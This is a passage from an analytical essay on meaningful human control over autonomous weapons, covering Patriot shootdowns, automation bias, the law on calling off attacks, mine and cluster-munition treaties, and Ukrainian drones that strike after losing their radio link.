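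Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control in a particular attack, besides the ability to abort. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, must know enough about the situation, and must be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of simply trusting it. The tactical director on 2 April lacked the first, so he could still have given the wrong order even with complete knowledge of the situation.

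Their other three cases are airliner shootdowns, which are harder to blame on automatic fire. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. Ding connects this error with the display, which did not show the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing readings. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. The crew had tried to ask their superiors for permission but could not reach them, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the launcher was probably in manual mode. It remains uncertain how much control humans had over the Russian-made Buk that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298.

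The study shows that a human decision can be as poor as an automatic one when the person has no time or misreads the screen. It doesn't show how often this happens, because something went badly wrong in all four of its cases. It also argues more broadly that states have come to accept this limited control without openly deciding to. American law offers some support for this. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says officials believe that little more than "a warm body" at the control station meets the requirement for human control.

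### Automation bias

Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output. An operator may not look at evidence that contradicts the computer, or may see it and defer to the computer anyway. Better displays can help operators notice the evidence, but they do less to stop operators from discounting it.

Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight with a computer's help. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, participants who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator also approves what a computer proposes, and requiring that approval does not ensure that the operator checks the proposal.

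Learning more about AI may not reduce automation bias at first. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested preregistered predictions by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course for operators could therefore increase over-trust before further training reduces it. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey rather than operators facing an incoming missile.

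*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public, and gives reasons to expect officers to be more susceptible. The speed of battle may push them to delegate decisions even to systems they know make errors, and the average officer may lack the technical background to understand the risks. Instructors had also told the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the machine, a pressure that a survey can't easily reproduce.

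### Standards for a supervisor

Sharkey argues that people make quick, automatic judgements by default, and that in doing so they suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. They can correct these judgements by deliberating more slowly, but that takes time and attention. He uses this distinction to rank five levels of human control.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
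| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really can deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable because of automation bias |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable because it leaves no room for doubt |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

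Semi-automatic Patriot belongs at level 3, automatic Patriot and Phalanx at level 4, and boxed autonomy at level 5. Sharkey rejects all three levels. He requires the operator to be aware of the target area and able to react to changes, to take an active mental part in the attack, to have time to deliberate on the target's importance and the likely harm, and to have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. No one can deliberate in seven seconds, so taken literally his conditions would rule out Phalanx's automatic mode even against a missile about to hit the ship.

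Sharkey objects to level 4 partly on legal grounds, because a veto system attacks unless someone objects, which undermines the presumption of civilian status. This objection is serious for an unidentified aircraft, but much less so for a mortar shell. He also presents the 2003 shootdowns as errors caused by a fast veto, but that description fits them only loosely. In the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado chose to launch. In the other case, the tactical director did not realise that he was starting an attack he might need to veto.

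The ICRC sets a less demanding standard for supervision, which requires situational awareness, enough time and a means to intervene. In the 2003 incidents, situational awareness was fairly clearly what was missing. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire and had about a minute to think, but they had almost no outside information. The tactical director could have kept the launchers on standby, and operators could still abort a Patriot missile in flight. But he didn't have an accurate idea of what was in the sky or what mode his own weapons were in, and an abort button would not have given him that information.

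The ICRC calls supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" but does not consider them sufficient, citing automation bias, poor awareness and the "moral buffer", meaning that people may feel less responsible for harm when a machine stands between them and the result.

### Is weak supervision a reason to do without it?

A defender of boxed autonomy could conclude from all this that supervision is worth little, so little would be lost by removing it. Hawley provides the best evidence for this conclusion, though he doesn't set out to support it. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and a general once described the Patriot operator's job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He doubts that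 anyone can reasonably expect reliable supervision of such a complex system.

CNA adds that people also make mistakes when they make every firing decision themselves. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. CNA therefore wants more control during planning. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, planners could have set up protected corridors for returning aircraft. In Afghanistan, commanders did some of the work earlier, such as studying normal daily life in an area before an operation, and civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA's approach resembles the philosophical case for unsupervised use, that people can exercise control through the limits they set before launch.

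But the Afghan measures supported a human decision to fire rather than replacing it. If Patriot's supervision was close to worthless, then its record is close to that of an unsupervised weapon. The system was given areas to defend and programmed target profiles, yet two of its eleven engagements killed allies. Better limits might have prevented both, but anyone who uses the shootdowns to dismiss supervision has to accept them as evidence about limits too.

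The shootdowns also do not show how many mistakes supervisors prevent. No board of inquiry investigates when a crew rightly spares an aircraft. Without a count of those cases, nobody can say whether Patriot crews stopped most wrong launches in 2003 or hardly any.

The evidence does show that better supervision was possible. Another aircraft had already identified the F/A-18 as friendly, and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. This is a reason to improve supervision before allowing more autonomy. The Army has since added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

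Ding argues that work to improve supervision has to start long before a crew uses the system. Patriot's developers did not seek user feedback until the design was nearly complete, when it was too late to change much. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses usable interfaces and adequate training, but expects AI to make both harder to achieve. Even dashboards designed to explain an AI system's conclusions give the operator more to interpret. Requiring good supervision before weapons are deployed could therefore delay some of them for a very long time, though critics of autonomous weapons may accept that delay.

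More supervision can also stop a weapon from doing its job. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the order effectively disabled Patriot. No more missiles came, so the coalition suffered no losses from the order. Hawley still accepts near-autonomous operation against a salvo too large for a crew to handle.

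However, that order was a kind of supervision that does not depend on reflexes. People noticed that the system was making mistakes and withdrew its permission to fire. A ship's crew can similarly take Phalanx out of automatic mode minutes before a friendly helicopter arrives. Even if a veto in the last few seconds does little, the power to switch the weapon off beforehand may matter a lot. Boxed autonomy removes both, because a commander can change the limits for the next munition she launches but not for one that is already searching.

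The usual justification for automatic missile defence also does not apply to a munition that loiters for hours. Phalanx has to fire by itself because the missile would arrive before a person could react. The Harpy seldom has to strike a ground radar that quickly, and an operator with a working link would often have time to check what is beside the radar.

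## The law of mines and the duty to call off an attack

Checking what is beside a radar before striking it may be a legal duty as well as a sensible precaution. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose refugees begin to use a road behind a ridge after a commander has sent a munition there. She won't learn of the change, and could not call the munition back if she did. This is the strongest legal argument against boxed autonomy, because the duty continues after launch and careful planning does not obviously satisfy it.

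The wording is open to dispute. Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets, whereas Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must act and does not contain the word "feasible". A strict reader may conclude that a force must always keep someone in a position to stop an attack. But the duty arises only when something "becomes apparent", which cannot happen if the commander has no view of the area. Read literally, the rule would therefore let a force avoid the duty by not watching the area.

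Critics avoid that result by relying on Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, report that some governments and experts read it as indirectly requiring users to supervise autonomous weapons and keep the ability to intervene. Nine states, including Austria, Brazil and Germany, took this position in a joint commentary, and so did Venezuela on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement.

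Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They include prisoners, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise "in the circumstances", as out of the fight, so an attacker who did not look is not automatically excused. A defender of boxed autonomy can answer that the circumstances include having no view of the target, as they do for an artillery crew firing over a hill. A critic can reply that the commander created those circumstances by choosing the weapon.

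How far Article 41 restricts a box depends on what the weapon attacks. It directly restricts a weapon that attacks people, because a soldier who raises his hands may still match the target profile. Article 42 is harder to satisfy, because someone who parachutes from a stricken aircraft into enemy territory must have a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless he is plainly committing a hostile act. An unsupervised weapon would have to recognise him and give him that chance. Article 41 is less restrictive for a weapon that attacks tanks, since it forbids making a surrendering person "the object of attack" and the weapon's object is the tank. If the crew have climbed out and are waving a white cloth beside it, the tank remains a lawful target, and the proportionality rule mentions only harm to civilians. The strike may still kill the crew, whereas a supervisor could have stopped it.

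### Suchman's argument about distinction

*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) gives a more general reason to doubt that a machine can apply a legal judgement where nobody is watching. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who had spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, presented the paper to the Geneva delegates.

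Suchman's argument starts from how people follow rules. An order to fire only on combatants does not explain how to recognise one in a particular street at dusk. A trained soldier works this out by interpreting the situation, and the law relies on this ability without spelling out how to exercise it. A machine's designers have to specify in advance the conditions under which it should act, and nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. Protocol I defines civilians as everyone outside certain categories of fighters, and requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilian. An infrared camera may show that a shape is a person but not which category the person belongs to. Suchman concludes that weapons which select human targets by themselves violate humanitarian law.

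A defender of the box can object that the commander, not the munition behind the ridge, applied the rule of distinction when she satisfied herself that the only tanks in the rectangle were the enemy's. Suchman partly answers this with a point from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Software may carry out its specification perfectly even when the conditions the specification assumes do not hold. Engineers can test in simulation whether the software does what they specified, but this can never assure them that it will be reliable in real use. The munition might recognise tanks without error and still destroy an allied one that arrived after launch.

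Her conclusion applies only to people and the things they occupy, such as tanks, other vehicles and buildings. It excludes defences that respond to unambiguous signals from uncrewed devices, such as incoming missiles. Her claim that AI research had made no progress on situational awareness is about the machines of 2016. Systems that interpret images have improved greatly since then, so the claim needs new evidence. A much better munition might detect the refugees by itself and abort the attack.

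Whether that would satisfy Article 57(2)(b) depends on how one understands the law's purpose. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states and experts see humanitarian law mainly as a means of preventing unlawful effects. For them, a munition that reliably aborts when it should complies with the law, and the only open question is whether the technology can do this. Others hold that people must make the judgements themselves, because a sensor reading cannot establish whether harm to civilians is "excessive" compared with a military advantage. They often conclude that the user must assess proportionality before the attack. That requirement is compatible with a box if the assessment is still valid when the weapon strikes.

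### What a force can feasibly do

Defenders of unsupervised weapons reply that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* records Britain's understanding that Article 57(2)(b) binds only those with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". The commander behind the ridge has the authority but lacks the practical possibility. Article 57(2)(b) does not contain the word "feasible", but the ICRC's formulation of the customary rule does, requiring the parties to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The customary rule also applies to states outside the protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

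Ordinary practice supports this reading. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and many missiles accept no commands after launch. If the law required attackers to be able to call off every attack until impact, these weapons would be unlawful, and hardly any government believes they are. Some of the states whose views Boulanin and colleagues collected make this argument about "fire and forget" missiles.

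But whether a precaution is feasible depends on when it is judged. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), an amended agreement under the same convention as the Geneva talks, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. It lists the availability of alternatives as one of those circumstances. A commander without a radio link can do nothing at the moment of impact, but she may have had alternatives at launch. Boulanin and colleagues observe that governments that rely on feasibility have not said at which moment it should be judged.

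Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires commanders to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. The feasibility argument excuses a commander from recalling a munition that she can't recall, but she must still justify choosing it. If she had a Harop with a working link that would have done the job equally well, sending a Harpy is hard to defend. Her choice is easier to justify if enemy jamming would have cut the link anyway.

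Governments also shape what commanders can feasibly do, because if an army buys only weapons that cannot be supervised, its commanders will be unable to supervise attacks for years. Article 36 of the protocol partly addresses this by requiring a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state could conclude that a weapon is lawful only in certain kinds of box.

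We can test the comparison with shells and missiles by asking how much time passes between the last human decision and the impact, and whether a person chose the specific target. The flight times in the table are approximate, and the cruise missile is a hypothetical one that flies at 900 kilometres an hour.

| Weapon | Time from last human decision to impact | What the person chose |
|---|---|---|
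| Ordinary artillery shell | About a minute | A place |
| BONUS shell | About a minute, ending in a brief search | A small area, where sensors pick out vehicles |
| Cruise missile with no link, fired from 900 km away | About an hour | A particular building |
| Munition behind the ridge | The flight plus up to forty minutes | A kind of object within 50 square kilometres |
| Harpy at its full endurance | Up to nine hours | A kind of radar signal within a chosen area |

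A cruise missile may fly for longer than a munition with boxed autonomy searches, so time alone does not separate boxed autonomy from accepted practice. But the missile's planners picked a building, perhaps after weeks of study, and it will be the same building when the missile arrives. The main uncertainty is who will be near it. The BONUS artillery shell already lets a sensor choose the target, but it searches a small area for a very short time, so the gunners' information has little chance to go out of date.

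The munition behind the ridge combines the missile's delay with the BONUS shell's ability to select among targets. By the time it strikes, the commander may be wrong about what the target is and what surrounds it. Shells and missiles show that the law does not always require a way to call off an attack, but they are weak evidence that a force may give up that ability for a long search over a large area. A commander could make the munition much more comparable to a shell or missile by shrinking the box, for example to a five-minute search of a valley that a drone has just photographed.

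### How large an attack may be

Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. It doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends, or how many strikes one attack may include. Since the duties on proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, the scope of an attack determines what the commander has to judge.

Suppose she releases ten munitions to hunt tanks in the rectangle over a day. Her intelligence suggests that nine tanks are in open ground and a tenth is beside a farmhouse where six people live. If the whole day's search is one attack, she weighs up to six deaths against ten tanks and may decide that the harm is not excessive. If each strike is a separate attack, someone has to weigh six deaths against a single tank, and may well decide that the tenth strike is unlawful. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records Australia's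 understanding that military advantage means a contribution to "the objective of the military attack involved". On that understanding, a commander who defines her attack broadly can weigh the harm against a broader advantage.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to identify the start of an attack. A lawyer could look for the moment when a person or object comes into direct danger. For the munition, this might be when the camera settles on a tank, or much earlier, when the munition starts to compare everything in the rectangle with its profile. Alternatively, the lawyer could look for the human act that sets the violence in motion. The 1996 mines protocol follows this approach, because it counts "any placement" of mines that breaks certain rules as indiscriminate use. A soldier can therefore violate the protocol by laying a mine, before anyone steps on it. The equivalent act for an autonomous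 weapon would probably be activation, or the start of the search if the weapon first has to fly to its area. In a 2019 working paper, the United States argued instead that activating a weapon might not be an attack.

Boxed autonomy faces a difficulty whether "attack" is defined narrowly or broadly. If an attack is only the final strike, the legal judgement must be made when no person can make it. If an attack is the whole search, the commander can make the judgement at launch, but the duty to suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful continues throughout the search.

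It also matters when an attack ends, because a new attack needs a new assessment. An operator who changes the target profile in mid-flight has arguably begun a new attack, but one who pauses and resumes the same attack may not have. This complication does not arise for a weapon without a communications link, because nobody can change its instructions after launch.

Protocol I sets one outer limit in Article 51(5)(a), which forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, a village or a similar concentration of civilians as one. A commander may not draw a rectangle around a town and call every military vehicle inside it a single target, but the article does not stop her from treating a tank battalion spread over empty desert as one objective. Some states go further and regard a defined area of heavy fighting, which planners call a "kill box", as a place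 where anyone or anything may be presumed a lawful target. Other states and several campaigning organisations dispute this.

The kind of objective also affects how long a commander's judgement that it is a lawful target remains valid. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as a base. A school that troops are using as a headquarters is a military objective only because of that use, and it stops being one when they leave. No sensor reading of the building would show the change, so a commander who included it in a target profile would be relying on the troops to stay.

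Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, argues that people must exercise active and constant control over every individual attack, though this control may be periodic if it is frequent enough. Brehm also requires limits on the area and duration of each attack, so that people can notice changes and adjust the operation in time. Boxed autonomy, by contrast, uses such limits to replace supervision. Brehm holds that the law is stricter outside the conduct of hostilities, such as in policing, where human rights law requires a person to take part in every use of force. A box that might be lawful in a tank battle would then be unlawful for the same army guarding a checkpoint among civilians.

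### Mines at sea and on land

States have regulated mines for more than a century, and a mine can go off with nobody watching because the person who laid it may be far away.

The oldest of these treaties still cited is the 1907 Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Its Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. The rule therefore expressly allows a mine to remain dangerous for up to an hour after its user loses control of it. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

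Anchored mines have no fixed time limit while they stay in place. Article 3 requires every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and commits the warring states to do their utmost to make the mines harmless "within a limited time". If the mines cease to be under surveillance, the state that laid them must notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The delegates thus set a looser limit for anchored mines, whose positions the state could announce, than for mines that could drift anywhere.

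The convention has weaknesses as a precedent. It applies only if every state fighting in a war is a party to it, and an article titled *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that this condition has never strictly been met. It also does not cover influence mines, which respond to a ship's magnetic field or sound without contact. But the same article finds that the convention has influenced the customary law on sea mines. According to the convention's preamble, the states could not yet forbid contact mines and wanted to reduce the harm, so they were making a concession to military practice rather than declaring such mines harmless to shipping.

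The 1996 protocol on land mines set numerical standards for how reliably their built-in time limits must work. If artillery or aircraft scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within thirty days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, for instance when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could therefore comply even if 1,000 failed to self-destruct on time and ten still worked after 120 days. States could postpone these requirements for older stocks by up to nine years. The figures show that the drafters expected some of the time limits to fail and restricted how often that could happen.

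Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless the force uses a guarded minefield. In that case it must mark the perimeter, keep civilians out with a fence or other means, have military personnel monitor the area, and clear the mines before leaving. The protocol thus treats a timer and human monitoring as substitutes, which is the exchange that boxed autonomy proposes. But the people watching the fence maintain the conditions that make the simple target profile acceptable, by keeping civilians away from the mines. They do not approve each explosion. Suchman accepts that autonomous systems can be reliable where people can specify and stabilise the surroundings. A well-kept fence does this for a minefield, but the commander behind the ridge cannot do it for her rectangle.

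For directional mines, which throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, the protocol waives the fence requirement for up to 72 hours. During that time, the mines must be right beside the unit that placed them, and soldiers must watch the area and keep civilians out.

The protocol's rules are looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines. These mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible". The mechanism should work once the mine no longer serves its military purpose, but the protocol sets no number of days. The rules therefore give an army more freedom when the target profile is restricted to vehicles, although that profile includes buses and tractors. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes evidence that American aircraft may have scattered such mines in or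 near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

### The ban and the withdrawals

The Mine Ban Treaty, which many states adopted in 1997, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, even if they are fenced off or disarm themselves after a few hours. It defines these as mines that explode because a person is present, close or touching them. A similar charge that a soldier watches and fires by hand falls outside the definition. The treaty's members therefore accept such explosives against people only when a human triggers them, and do not treat preset limits on time or area as a substitute.

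Opponents of autonomous weapons that target people can fairly cite this as a precedent, but the reasons for the ban only partly apply to these weapons. The preamble, printed in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, refers to mostly civilian victims and severe consequences "for years after emplacement". A munition that reliably disarms after forty minutes does not leave farmland dangerous for years. However, its target profile may still match the wrong people during those forty minutes, and if the disarming mechanism fails, an unexploded warhead remains on the ground.

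The treaty has recently lost members for the first time. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each withdrawal took effect after six months. Because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined, the treaty still had 162 parties in November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The other members rejected the suspension at their December meeting because the treaty doesn't allow one and no state can leave it while fighting a war.

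The departing governments cited the threat from Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that some delegations acknowledged these governments' security concerns, while others denied that any military use could outweigh the harm to people. The withdrawals are evidence that the five governments think they need mines, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone controls a mine after laying it. The five remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so its rule requiring a timer or a guarded fence still applies to them.

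The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. If Poland laid 15 million mines that only just met the 1996 standard, up to 1.5 million could fail to self-destruct within thirty days, and up to 15,000 could still work after 120. Nobody expects Poland to lay them all, but even a small failure rate can leave thousands of dangerous weapons when armies use them in bulk. Cheap autonomous munitions would raise the same problem.

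The United States never joined the ban, and its latest policy relies heavily on time limits. Abramson reports that a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in December 2025 lifts geographic restrictions and lets regional commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines. Treaty members regard the same mines as illegal. The two sides disagree about whether a limited duration can make up for a target profile that any passer-by matches.

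Casualty figures cannot settle the question because they don't isolate the harm from mines with working timers. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84% of them civilians. That total shows how dangerous uncleared weapons are, but it includes casualties from old shells and improvised devices, and many of the victims were in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty.

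### Sensor-fuzed munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treats a machine's choice of target more favourably. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, many of which explode wherever they land or lie unexploded for years. Its definition of these weapons excludes a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

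The treaty's limit on the number of submunitions allows the BONUS shell, which carries two, but not the CBU-97 bomb, which carries forty. The negotiators evidently thought that a submunition that searches for a vehicle endangers civilians less than one that explodes at random, so the sensor that selects the target is one of the treaty's safeguards.

Advocates of boxed autonomy can cite the exemption as a case in which states accepted a weapon that nobody supervises after firing, but the case is narrow. The exemption's conditions do not limit the area or duration of the search, but a submunition falling from a shell searches only briefly and over a small area. The exemption was not written to address munitions that circle for hours. Any use of an exempt weapon can still be unlawful, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply.

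### What the treaties tolerate

The treaties differ in how much they demand when nobody is watching.

| Weapon and treaty | Limit on time | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine, 1907 | One hour after control ends | None on where it may drift |
| Anchored contact mine, 1907 | "A limited time", with no figure | Notice of the danger zone once surveillance ends |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine, 1996 | 30 days and 120 days, with permitted failure rates | Records, and a warning if circumstances permit |
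| Anti-personnel mine in a guarded area, 1996 | None while the guard lasts | Marking, exclusion of civilians, monitoring and clearance |
| Scattered anti-vehicle mine, 1996 | Until it has served its purpose, as far as feasible | Records, and a warning if circumstances permit |
| Anti-personnel mine, 1997 | Banned whatever the duration | No exception for a timer or a fence |
| Exempt sensor-fuzed munition, 2008 | None stated | Fewer than ten submunitions, each seeking a single target |

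This record supports the view that Article 57(2)(b) requires an ability to call off an attack only where that is feasible. If the article always required it, an unattended mine would have been unlawful in 1996, and states would have had no reason to negotiate how many days it could stay armed. McFarland also notes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of human intervention, yet armed forces leave land and sea mines unsupervised for considerable periods. A strict reader can answer that a treaty on mines makes an exception only for mines, but must then also explain fire-and-forget missiles, since the argument from them doesn't depend on a special treaty.

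Anchored sea mines and scattered anti-vehicle mines make it harder to argue that the law tolerates a box only for narrow targets and short periods, because they may stay armed for a long time and respond to civilian ships or vehicles. The argument does fit the one-hour limit on drifting mines, the sensor-fuzed shell, and the ban on mines that any person can set off. But the positions of anchored and scattered mines are at least roughly fixed, so an army or navy can record them and warn people to stay away. Such warnings do not stop a minefield from blocking a road.

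Fencing and warnings are much less practical for a loitering munition. Nobody can fence off 50 square kilometres of enemy territory, and a warning specific enough to help civilians would also tell the tank crews to hide. A drifting mine is a closer comparison because the person who releases it cannot know where it will explode. Forty minutes behind the ridge would fall within the one-hour limit set for drifting mines in 1907, but a nine-hour Harpy flight would exceed it. That limit may be too strict for the Harpy, which attacks only matching signals, whereas a contact mine explodes against any ship. No treaty in force sets a time limit for loitering munitions.

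McFarland proposes treating the question as one of risk management. The responsible person should monitor for developments that would unacceptably raise the chance of a violation, and respond to them. If the weapon has no link, she can do neither after launch, so the limits she sets beforehand must keep the risk acceptable even if such developments occur. This standard is demanding, though a very short search in a well-studied place might meet it. The standard also gives her a reason to prefer a weapon with a link whenever the link is likely to work.

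## Drones in Ukraine that attack after losing their radio link

Both armies in Ukraine jam satellite navigation and the radio channels that carry commands to a drone and video back from it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before their drone reaches its target. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays the interview, a steep dive can also break the connection to the Hornet, a strike drone that Ukraine uses behind the front and that communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Operators therefore tend to lose contact near the end of an attack, when a last look at the target would be most useful.

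The main military reason for accepting boxed autonomy is that supervision depends on a radio link, which the enemy can cut. If an army could attack only while someone was watching, its enemy could stop the attacks by jamming. With the link jammed, the commander would have to choose between an unsupervised drone and no attack, or perhaps an artillery barrage that does more damage to everything nearby.

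Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the Ukrainian military's central aim for new technology was to take soldiers out of direct combat. UNIAN adds that autonomy might let one person run many drones at once. Ukraine would have this second motive even without jamming, so a remedy for jamming may not address it.

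### Three responses to a lost link

Many of the drones in Ukraine that news reports call autonomous do different things when they lose their radio link. With target lock, an operator marks a target on video, and the drone follows it to impact even if the link drops. Other drones end the mission by returning, landing or destroying themselves. In an area search, the drone looks for objects that match its target profile and attacks one that no person has seen.

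Only drones that search an area for a target have boxed autonomy in the full sense. A drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition because a person selected its target, even though nobody can stop it during the final approach. US policy on semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact makes a similar distinction.

Ending the mission comes closest to what iPRAW wanted, a failure mode that halts the use of force at once. Many consumer camera drones fly back to their starting point when they lose the signal. An army has less reason to want a cheap one-way drone back, and the crew may not want an armed drone to return. There is little public evidence about which strike drones in Ukraine, if any, end their missions when the link fails.

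The table sorts the better-documented cases by what officials, makers and researchers have said about them.

| Drone or operation | Reported behaviour without a link | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hornet, used by Ukraine | Continues towards a target the operator marked | Target lock |
| Ukrainian drones with the TFL-1 module | Continue towards a target the operator marked | Target lock |
| Standard Russian Molniya | Continues towards a target the operator marked | Target lock |
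| Bumblebee, used by Ukraine | Works with or without a pilot | Unclear |
| Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Followed a planned route, with warheads that armed on detecting a target | Between target lock and area search |
| Later versions of the Russian V2U | Searches for targets and selects one | Probably area search |
| Ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Attacked whatever they detected | Area search, according to one developer |
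| Russian Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Selected an object at a petrol station its operators had chosen | Area search in a tiny area, according to Ukrainian investigators |

In Operation Spiderweb, it is hard to say whether people or drones chose the targets. Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian air bases in trucks and said they hit 41 aircraft. Its planners had chosen the bases and expected to find bombers there, but where the signal failed, a drone attacked when it detected a target. The Bumblebee drone is also hard to classify, because the description of it is ambiguous. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) cites a Ukrainian brigade's account that the drone can pick out a target, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone steers itself to a target someone has marked, or that nobody marks the target.

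### What target lock achieves

The best-known hit rates come from drones with target lock or similar final guidance. CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so forces could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. According to the Kyiv Independent, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company that makes the TFL-1, said that preliminary results from one brigade showed an increase from 20% to 80%.

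Guidance probably raises the success rate, but the exact size of the increase is doubtful. Azhnyuk sells the product, and CSIS relied partly on people who sell similar ones. Neither result comes from a controlled trial in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of target with and without guidance. CSIS says that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point, so a "hit" may be a near miss. Its summary that strikes became three to four times as likely to succeed fits only a starting rate of 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

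Even so, better guidance could reduce the danger to bystanders. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones needed for each hit from 6.7 to 1.3, and the number that miss from 5.7 to 0.3. Some drones that miss crash without exploding, but losing fewer armed drones over a town still puts fewer people at risk.

Hit rates do not show whether the operator chose the right target. According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the software in systems such as the TFL-1 takes over only after the operator has identified and marked the target. Hit rates for these systems, including the 80% figure, therefore provide little support for area search, in which the software selects the target.

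Target lock is also fairly easy to reconcile with accepted practice. CSIS reports that software could lock on to a target from about one kilometre away in combat and two in good conditions. A drone flying at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour would cover those distances in 36 and 72 seconds. Those times are close to an artillery shell's flight time, and the drone's operator has chosen a particular object rather than a place.

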